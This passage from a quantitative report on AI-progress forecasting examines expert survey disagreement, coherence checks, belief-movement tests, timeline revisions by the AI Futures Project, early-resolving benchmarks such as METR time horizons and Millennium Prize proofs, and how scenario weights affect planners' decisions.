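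For rapid progress, the middle half of the economists' answers covered about 13 percentage points, which suggests a standard deviation of around 10 points. With an average of 14%, the total variance is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12, and disagreement contributes 0.10² = 0.01, or about 8% of the total. For slow progress, the middle half covered 43 points and the standard deviation was probably between 25 and 32, so disagreement contributes between 25% and just over 40%. Most economists agreed that rapid progress was unlikely but possible, but they disagreed more about slow progress, which some thought improbable and others expected.

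With 69 economists, the random error in the average probability would be about 3 to 4 points for slow progress and a little over 1 point for rapid progress. The average for slow progress should therefore depend more on which economists reply. Chance alone can't explain an 8-point gap between surveys on rapid progress.

### Coherence checks

The economic-effects survey asked each person for economic forecasts under all three scenarios and for an overall forecast that allowed for their uncertainty about which would happen. These answers should fit together. Suppose an expert gives the scenarios probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and expects annual economic growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in them. The overall forecast should then be about

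0.40 × 2% + 0.45 × 3% + 0.15 × 4% = 2.75%.

Karger and colleagues checked that the scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that the conditional forecasts were consistent with the overall one. They also looked for possible but suspicious answers, such as growth that was higher under moderate progress than under either slow or rapid progress, effects in the opposite direction from what almost everyone else expected, and numbers so extreme that they might be typing errors. For employment, they checked whether the forecast shares of workers in different sectors, plus the unemployed, added up to more than 100%.

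The researchers emailed the experts and superforecasters with flagged answers and invited them to reconsider, but did not contact the public. People could keep an unusual forecast if they meant it, and those who spent substantial time on the review could receive another $50. The researchers then removed a person's forecasts for a given outcome and year only if the overall forecast was still outside the range of the three conditional ones. For example, an expert who expected growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios couldn't consistently expect 5% overall.

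The numbers removed for three of the main outcomes were:

| | Experts (of 121) | Superforecasters (of 38) | Public (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 8 | 3 | 106 |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 10 | 3 | 115 |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 10 | 1 | 133 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 12 | 4 | 143 |
| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 12 | 2 | 144 |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 15 | 2 | 141 |

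Between 7% and 12% of the experts still failed after a chance to correct their answers, so their initial failure rate may well have been higher. The public's rate of 26% to 36% isn't fairly comparable with the experts' rate, because nobody asked the public to revise their answers.

Correcting and removing these answers had little effect on the medians. The economists' forecast of annual growth to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. The AI experts' forecast for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress fell from 55% to 54%. The superforecasters' growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, one of the larger changes.

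This doesn't show that the scenario weights are equally robust. The researchers removed economic forecasts but kept the scenario probabilities of everyone in the final sample, including people whose other answers were inconsistent. The range check also permits serious contradictions. The expert in the example could give an overall growth forecast of 3.9% and pass, because that is between 2% and 4%. But that average would require a weight of at least 90% on rapid progress, and the expert gave it 15%.

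A separate check did compare each overall forecast with the average implied by the person's scenario weights, but it flagged only differences of more than five times the overall forecast. In the example, the expert's forecast would have been flagged only if it was below about 0.46% growth. Some tolerance is reasonable, because respondents gave medians and the median of a mixture need not equal the weighted average of the medians. But a threshold this wide is only useful for catching large errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, and not for determining whether the expert's weight for rapid progress should be 10% or 20%.

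## Repeated surveys and milestones that have arrived

The surveys of the 2030 scenarios differ in wording, respondents and date. LEAP's organisers can remove the first two differences by asking the same people the same question repeatedly. Experts still read the news between waves, so an analyst who sees a probability rise from 20% to 35% has to decide whether the news justified the change.

### How much movement is too much

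Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a way to judge a series of forecasts without judging the news. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who follows the rules of probability, over any period and with any kind of evidence,

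expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty.

When the probability changes from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The forecaster already knows p, and p′ should equal p on average, so this quantity should average zero.

Take an expert who gives a milestone a 20% chance, so the uncertainty is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. A year from now, the expert will be at 50% (a one-in-four chance) or at 10% (three in four). The expected movement is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03. The expected uncertainty a year from now is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.13, which is also a fall of 0.03. After that, the milestone either arrives or misses its deadline:

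| Path of the forecast | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 50% → 100% | 12.5% | 0.34 |
| 20% → 50% → 0% | 12.5% | 0.34 |
| 20% → 10% → 100% | 7.5% | 0.82 |
| 20% → 10% → 0% | 67.5% | 0.02 |

The average movement, weighted by the probability of each path, is 0.16, which equals the initial uncertainty. But an expert who dropped to 10% and then saw the milestone arrive would have moved five times as much as expected without making any mistake, so a single path can't prove that a forecaster is irrational.

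An extreme path can still be strong evidence. Since movement can't be negative and should average 0.16, the chance that it totals more than 3.2 is at most 5%. To reach 3.2, the expert would have to go from 20% to 60% and back ten times, which nobody could do in a yearly survey. No such limit exists for forecasters who barely move, because they may have seen no useful evidence.

The test works better on many forecasts than on one. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so this seems to be a personal trait. Noise also counts as movement. If an expert's answers vary at random by about 5 percentage points, each revision adds about 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, and twelve monthly revisions add 0.06,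 more than a third of the 0.16 expected in the example.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people revise their probabilities too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. If AI experts did the same, they would overreact to each new model release and underreact to rare decisive evidence, and the two errors could cancel out in a test of the total movement in their probabilities.

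The test requires repeated probabilities for one fixed event, but many AI forecasts are dates, and a rational forecaster's median date can move in a predictable direction. Someone who gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 has a median of 2030. When they learn the actual year, their median will become either 2027 or 2030, so its expected value is about 2029, a year earlier than their current median.

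### The same people, asked again

Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to ask the same people twice for forecasts of AI progress. In 2019 they contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey of AI researchers, got 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts. These people saw the same definition of high-level machine intelligence and the same answer format both times. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

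The forecasts of the 49 people moved 14 years later, but the sample was too small for the shift to be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues took the nearly identical dates from the whole 2016 sample and the new respondents of 2019 as a sign of stability. But the new respondents were forecasting an easier milestone, so expectations may have shifted later between these two groups too.

The new respondents also expected some nearer milestones much sooner than the 2016 respondents had. They expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, rather than 2059. Yet their date for human-level AI remained stable, perhaps because they thought writing novels revealed little about general ability. They may instead have revised the earlier milestone without considering what it implied for the later one, in which case the stable date was a mistake.

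LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040, described in the first section, had a larger matched sample. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, but the averages moved little:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

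A planner who tracked only the average could miss most of the movement. If everyone who moved by more than a level had moved by exactly 1.5 levels and nobody else had moved, the 15% who moved up and the 11% who moved down would have raised the average by only 0.06, while the average size of a change across the whole panel would have been 0.39.

Some of the change was presumably learning. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share of experts who thought level 8, a "technology of the century" like electricity, was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The rest could be noise. If all the changes were noise with a bell-shaped distribution, each answer would have a typical error of about 0.6 of a level, more than any group's average shift. The organisers could measure the noise by repeating the question after a week, when experts would have little news to learn from.

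A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update compared their own median dates with those of two of the group's forecasters, then looked more closely and withdrew much of the comparison. After thinking harder, they had arrived at slightly later dates, and they remarked that their views weren't very stable on reflection.

### Fresh samples

Most repeated surveys of AI researchers recruit new people each time. Grace and colleagues' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, but the 2023 survey also recruited from six publication venues instead of two, and researchers in different subfields may have different expectations. Because the samples were new, nobody can say how much of the shift came from people changing their minds.

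A matched panel solves that problem but has others. Only about a quarter of the 2016 respondents replied in 2019, and the people who stay in a panel may be unusually interested in forecasting. A survey can combine the two designs at little extra cost by recruiting thousands of new people and also contacting a few hundred previous respondents. If estimates shift by the same amount in both groups, the change is probably real.

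### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project keeps an unusually full record of its revisions. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving. The last row of the table below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

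| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of the early figures are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070 figure comes from a 30% forecast for 2040, and his 2030 figure comes from a statement about a "point of no return", which is a different event.

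The reasons for these changes vary in quality. In 2022 Lifland moved his forecast ten years earlier after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. In 2025 both forecasters moved their forecasts later. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and Kokotajlo thought events were running behind the group's AI 2027 scenario. But Lifland no longer remembers exactly why his median dropped to 2035 in mid-2024, and suspects that spending time with people who expected AGI sooner contributed.

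Others changed direction at about the same time. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recalled in January 2026 that new reasoning models had made short timelines popular in early 2025. He said that forecasts then moved out even further than before in the second half of the year (Wiblin, 2026). Surveying more experts doesn't show whether a shift shared by the whole field was justified.

In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, partly because of measurements by METR. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80%-success horizon he thought an AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. On a steady trend, that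 second change alone makes the date about six months earlier (log₂3 ≈ 1.6 doublings of 4 months each). His median for automated coding moved by about a year and a half, so a good part of the revision came from a judgement about what the measurements meant.

The next revision was small. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods in August, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version of the second method, Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2x and the speed-up needed for automated coding at 20x, and assumed that the excess over 1x doubles every five months. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding in May 2028. If the current speed-up were 4x, the average Anthropic's staff had reported, the date would be about September 2027. The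 three methods agreed closely, which reassured the group, but they share a model and the judgement of the same few people.

The August medians for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, a condition the group had not previously made explicit. Some of the difference between these dates and earlier ones could therefore come from that clarification rather than a change of mind.

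### November 2026

The largest recent revision came less than three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the doubling in the company's pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

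An outcome with a 4% chance can happen even if the model is right, but it is also a reason to suspect the model, and the group began looking for what had gone wrong. Fitting the existing model to the 1.7 gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters settled on 2027 for that milestone and put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

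The evidence was imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's 80% share is calculated in logarithms, which reproduces the group's 1.7, that range implies an AI effect of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check how much the report should have changed anyone's estimates.

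Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people revised their forecasts too much. METR measured the automation of AI research, which is evidence about one fork. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next fork, where automated researchers would have to produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, perhaps without enough data from other fields. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had called the revisions overdue, also worried that some people were now overreacting, and he put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

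The excess-movement test can't settle this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member of the group gave artificial general intelligence by the end of 2027 a 50% chance in January 2025, 20% in January 2026 and 50% again in November. The movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the uncertainty hasn't fallen at all. But a forecast that starts at 50% should move by 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. A final step from 50% to 0% or 100% at the deadline would add 0.25, for a total of 0.43, which is well short of proof of excess movement. The group could make a better test possible by publishing probabilities for a few dozen fixed events every quarter, alongside its medians.

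### Benchmarks that fell early

Researchers can also check forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the Persuasion Tournament's resolved questions. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

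LEAP's panel made a similar mistake in late 2025. Its median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The question counts the best score on any quarter's problems, so the result can't fall below 33% even if later problems are harder.

That result rests on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a commenter on the Institute's report pointed out. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one model's score, but it becomes more likely under a rule that counts the best of many attempts. The commenter also noted that older models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones.

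In the Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, most biosecurity experts expected that no language model would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. When researchers ran the test, a model had already reached that level. The experts were wrong about what AI could already do, so better information could have corrected their error without any skill at forecasting.

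### Three hours at 80%

In spring 2026, LEAP's panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left.

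In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. That figure isn't comparable to the experts' 3.4 hours, because it is for 50% success and comes from a new, harder set of tasks. The report also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon also grew at that rate from early May, it passed eight hours in early October and will be near 14 hours at the end of the year. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

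This extrapolation may be too high, because Mythos was above the long-run trend when METR tested it. But even a doubling time of seven months would give nearly seven hours by the end of December, about twice what the experts expected.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a different objection, that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. At OpenAI, the length of internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. An expert who doubted that AI would soon handle a full day of messy work could therefore have been right about real work but wrong about METR's benchmark. LEAP's question was about the benchmark, so a planner who wants a branch for useful automation would need a different question.

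### Two solved problems and the small print

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Before this September, mathematicians had solved only one. Then OpenAI's AI agents settled the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids, in 88 hours, according to Metz's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explained that the proof shows the equations can "blow up" in some situations. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he developed with Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the communities behind the proof checker Lean certified it the next day,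 according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A year earlier, LEAP had asked how likely AI was to solve one of these problems or substantially help solve one. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% among experts for 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

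The question can't resolve yet, although these forecasts look badly wrong. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute declares it solved, and its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have happened without AI. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave 2027 a probability of just 2% because of the two-year wait, and he will be right about that date even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

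For 2030, an expert's answer had to combine two judgements:

P(yes by 2030) = P(solved and published by the end of 2028) × P(recognised in time, given that).

An expert who gave the whole question a 20% chance and recognition 50% must have given the solution 40%, while one who also gave the whole question 20% but was sure of recognition must have given the solution 20%. The medians therefore don't show how surprised the experts should be. Now that the solutions exist, the first expert's probability for the whole question should be near 50% and the second's close to 100%, as long as publication follows in time.

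The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and its president has said that its rules date from before AI. The institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of its prize problems solved earlier, and a similar delay now would last until about 2033. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Alpöge released code before any traditional proof, so the institute's two-year waiting period may not have started.

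Forecasters on Metaculus answered related questions with different rules. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) requires a peer-reviewed proof by an AI working on its own. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) covers only the next problem to be solved.

| Question | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
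|---|---|---|
| LEAP, by 2027 | 2% (Mayland) | Too late for the two-year wait |
| LEAP, by 2030 | 20% | Open, and depends on the Clay Institute |
| LEAP, by 2040 | 60% | Open, with plenty of time for recognition |
| Metaculus, AI working independently | Median of December 2035 | Open, because people steered both projects |
| Metaculus, next problem | 38% in November 2025 | AI solved the next problem |

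Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. That estimate was off by only a few months, though a rival got there first. Mayland suspected that some panelists hadn't seen the remark and that others had given more weight to the small print, so part of the panel's disagreement may have had little to do with AI.

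### Updating the rest of the tree

When a milestone arrives, the planner gives that branch a weight of 1 and removes the alternatives. If the experts have already given conditional probabilities for what comes next, the planner can start using them. For example, the biosecurity experts' median estimate for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, but 1.5% if a language model matched the virologists. A model already had, so the 1.5% estimate applied.

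The harder problem is how far a milestone should move forks that it doesn't settle. That depends on how much likelier it was in some branches than in others. Two imaginary experts both start from 40% slow, 35% moderate and 25% rapid progress, and both think AI has only about a one-in-nine chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026. They disagree about what a solution would mean:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
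|---|---|---|---|
| Expert D: chance of a solution in each scenario | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Expert D: weights after the solution | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Expert E: chance of a solution in each scenario | 8% | 10% | 15% |
| Expert E: weights after the solution | 31% | 33% | 36% |

The proof surprises D and E about equally, but D raises the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 64%, while E raises it only to 36%. E might reason, as Mayland did when he considered how he could be wrong, that AI can excel at things people find hard and still fail at things they find easy. The rapid scenario includes a robot that can fix the plumbing, and a proof about prime numbers is weak evidence of that. To predict how experts will react to a milestone, researchers need to ask them how likely it is in each scenario, as well as what weight they give each scenario.

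Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. A year of fast gains should therefore give their forecasts somewhat more weight. But some people expect human-level AI to take much longer because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. They may have forecast the benchmarks just as well, and the gains are no reason to trust them less.

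Tadepalli's objection to the November revisions is also about how much of the tree one piece of evidence should change. Suppose there was a 20% chance of an automated researcher by the end of 2027 and, if that happened, a 50% chance that AI that outperforms experts at everything would follow within the same period. The path through both milestones then had a probability of 10%. If METR's report raises the first probability to 60% and the second stays the same, the path rises to 30%. If the second also rises to 75%, the path reaches 45%. Justifying the extra 15 points requires an argument about what follows automated research, which METR's measurements don't provide.

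An early arrival also leaves more time for the next milestone. Suppose an expert thinks automated coding is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2029, and gives automated research by 2030 an 80% chance in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. The expert will then give the automated research branch a weight of 55%, the average of the two. If coding is automated in 2027, the weight should rise to 80%, because the 2029 case no longer applies.

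### How little a few outcomes prove

When experts' benchmark forecasts were wrong, AI had usually reached the milestone sooner than they expected. The more closely these outcomes are connected, the weaker the evidence that the experts are badly calibrated and that all their probabilities for fast progress should be raised.

Suppose an expert gives each of five milestones a 20% chance of arriving within the year, and all five arrive. If the milestones were independent and the expert well calibrated, this would happen about three times in 10,000. But the expert may have expected a shared cause, such as a 20% chance of a breakthrough year in which each milestone had a 90% chance of arriving, with a 2.5% chance for each otherwise. Each milestone still has a 20% chance overall, but all five arrive together 12% of the time, so five arrivals in one year are not much stronger evidence against the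 expert's probabilities than one arrival would be.

Repeated misses in different years are better evidence. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament and again in LEAP's late 2025 survey, despite having three years to learn from the first mistake. This is a good reason to expect the same error on similar benchmarks, but a weaker reason to change the probability of a branch about household robots or the loss of human control, where different obstacles could apply.

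Checking long-range forecasts early can also be misleading. By the end of 2026, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can usually have resolved only as "yes", since a "no" has to wait for the deadline. Suppose experts gave a well-judged probability of 20% to each of 100 such events, and eight have happened by the end of 2026. Anyone who looked only at those eight would think the experts far too cautious, but 12 of the other 92 may still happen by 2030, which would bring the total to the expected 20.

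To avoid this, researchers can ask for probabilities at several dates, as LEAP did for the Millennium problems, and score every question when each date passes. Even then, they would need about 85 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting that events experts put at 10% happen 20% of the time. Such a doubling would matter a great deal for a branch such as rapid progress, to which the economists gave 14%. The AI milestones that have resolved so far are too few and too closely connected for researchers to detect it.

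## Planning models: when a change in weights changes the plan

In early 2026, the median expert in LEAP gave rapid progress a probability of 20%, while the median expert in the economic-effects survey gave it 10%. How much that difference matters to a planner depends on what the plan costs and what it would save.

### A cost of 10 against a loss of 80

Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a measure that would avert a loss of $80 million, but only if AI progress is rapid. With p as the probability of rapid progress, the expected saving is 80p, so the measure pays if 80p is more than 10. The switching threshold is the probability at which the best choice changes:

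threshold = cost / loss averted = 10/80 = 12.5%.

The two surveys therefore give opposite advice. If the loss is $500 million, the threshold drops to 2% and they agree.

| Weight of rapid progress | Net benefit, loss of 80 | Net benefit, loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −6 | +15 |
| 10% | −2 | +40 |
| 14% | +1.2 | +60 |
| 20% | +6 | +90 |

The 14% row uses the economists' mean from the economic-effects survey instead of their median of 10%, and this change alone reverses the decision for the smaller loss.

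Real measures are rarely this simple. If the measure prevents only half of the $80 million loss, the threshold doubles to 25%, and neither survey's probability is high enough to justify the spending. If it prevents the whole loss and also saves $8 million under moderate progress, the threshold falls to 7.5%. Both surveys gave moderate progress a median of about 50%, so the extra saving is worth about $4 million, which leaves $6 million to come from the rapid branch. Both surveys' probabilities for rapid progress exceed the new threshold, so the difference between them no longer affects the decision.

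Some policies change the probability of a scenario instead of the damage it does. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the odds would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy. If a $10 million policy cut the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 15%, it would save 5% of the loss, which is $4 million in the first case and $25 million in the second. A cut from 10% to 5% would save the same amount, so here the planner needs to know the size of the change but not the starting level.

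### Ranges and regret

A planner can also work with a range of weights. The middle half of experts gave rapid progress a probability of 5% to 20% in the economic-effects survey and 10% to 30% in LEAP. At any probability from 5% to 30%, a measure that costs 10 is worth buying if it averts a loss of more than 200 under rapid progress, and not worth buying if it averts less than 33. The choice depends on which experts the planner believes only if the averted loss is between those figures. This calculation takes minutes, and doing it first may show that no new survey is needed.

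Even when the threshold lies inside the range, the expected loss from choosing wrongly may be small. With a loss of 80, buying the measure wastes 2 on average if 10% is the right weight, and refusing it gives up an expected gain of 6 if 20% is right. If the planner finds the two weights equally credible, the average weight is 15% and buying the measure has an expected gain of 2. If the planner could learn which weight was right, they would skip the measure at 10% and buy it at 20%, for an average gain of 3. Settling the dispute is therefore worth 1, a tenth of what the measure costs. With a loss of 500, settling it is worth nothing, because the planner would buy the measure either way.

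Another approach uses regret instead of probabilities. Regret is the difference between how a choice turned out and how the best choice would have turned out. Buying the measure causes a regret of 10 if progress isn't rapid. Doing nothing causes a regret of 70 if progress is rapid, since the planner loses 80 and could have spent only 10. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret buys the measure.

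This "minimax regret" rule uses no probabilities, but a planner who follows it will adopt any such measure that averts losses of more than twice its cost. An expected-value planner would do the same after giving rapid progress a probability of 50%. Under the rule, for example, a planner would spend 10 to avert a loss of 25, which is worthwhile in expectation only if rapid progress has a probability above 40%. Very few of the experts surveyed would give it a probability that high.

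### Waiting for a milestone

Planners can often wait for evidence. The early sign from the first section, for example, has a 60% chance of appearing by next year if rapid progress is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of rapid progress will move to 25% if the sign appears and about 5% if it doesn't. Someone who starts at 20% will move to 43% or 11%. In both cases the 12.5% threshold lies between the two results, so if delay has no downside, both people should wait a year and buy the measure only if the sign appears.

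Delay usually costs something. If a measure bought next year would avert only 60 of the 80, the expected gains are:

| Weight of rapid progress | Act now | Wait for the sign | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 10% | −2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| 20% | +6 | +4.4 | 0 |

The planner should now drop the measure if the probability is below about 6%, wait if it is between 6% and 17%, and act at once if it is above 17%. The two surveys still lead to different plans, but the choice is between acting this year and waiting a year and perhaps acting then. If the loss is 500 and a year's delay again loses a quarter of the benefit, acting now is the better plan under both surveys.

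The gain from waiting depends on whether the government responds when the sign appears. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, but are wary of trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. If the government responded only half the time, waiting would be worth half as much, or 0.6 to the planner at 10% and 2.2 to the planner at 20%.

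Some responses also take too long to set up if work begins only after the sign appears. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance need years of legislation and administrative work. A planner could pay for that work now and leave the expensive part until the sign appears.

### Where the uncertainty about growth comes from

If scenario weights mattered greatly for the economy, knowing which scenario would occur should remove much of the uncertainty in economic forecasts. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of each forecast into four parts. They had asked for low, middle and high estimates, both overall and under rapid progress. They fitted a distribution to each set of estimates, then used the two distributions to work out a third for slow and moderate progress combined.

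To see where the parts come from, imagine drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's distribution. The outcome can vary for four reasons:

1. Each forecaster is unsure what will happen within a scenario. This part is the average of their individual variances.
2. Forecasters expect different outcomes in the same scenario. This part is the variance of their expected outcomes, averaged over the scenarios.
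3. Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will occur. This part is the average of p(1 − p) times the squared gap between the scenarios, where p is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress and the gap is the difference between the pooled expected outcomes.
4. Forecasters disagree about which scenario will occur. This part is the variance of the p's times the same squared gap.

The paper illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth:

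| | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% (standard deviation 0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The pooled chance of rapid progress is 25%. If we weight each forecaster by the probability they gave to the scenario, pooled growth is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise, a gap of 5.36 percentage points. The four parts of the variance are 0.47, 0.19, 4.74 and 0.65, which add up to about 6.05.

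In the imaginary case the scenarios explain nearly everything. For the real economists' forecasts of annual growth to 2030, they explain very little:

| Share of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios, own uncertainty | 8% | 78.7% |
| Within scenarios, disagreement | 3% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios, own uncertainty | 78% | 4.9% |
| Between scenarios, disagreement | 11% | 0.3% |

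Differences between scenarios account for about 5% of the economists' variance, and the figure for all the experts together is similar. The economists' share is 3% for labour force participation in 2030, 6% for wealth inequality, and 0.1% for median household income.

The 5%, the economists' standard deviation for growth (1.49 points) and their average probability of rapid progress (14%) imply that they expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress. Raising the weight of rapid progress from 10% to 20% would therefore raise expected growth by about 0.1 points, so a finance ministry that cares about average growth to 2030 can use either survey.

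Merging the slow and moderate progress scenarios hides some of the effect, because the difference between them then counts as uncertainty within a scenario. With the economists' median growth forecasts of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% for the three scenarios, a three-way split would raise the share from 5% to roughly 8% or 9%, which is still small.

Karger and colleagues use the result to answer the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Among these economists, disagreement about how a given scenario would affect growth was about fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario would happen. If that is right, a ministry would learn more by studying how firms adopt AI than by paying for a better estimate of the scenario weights.

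The calculation excludes people whose overall forecast was too narrow to be consistent with their forecast for rapid progress and the probability they gave to rapid progress. According to the paper's text, this removed 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, but a table in the appendix gives about 6% to 16%. Some of the people excluded may have had unusual views about rapid progress, and others may only have been careless.

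### Rare losses

A small share of the variance doesn't mean that the weights are unimportant for every decision. Suppose some disaster has a 5% chance of happening if progress is rapid and a 0.1% chance otherwise. If rapid progress has a weight of 10%, the overall chance is

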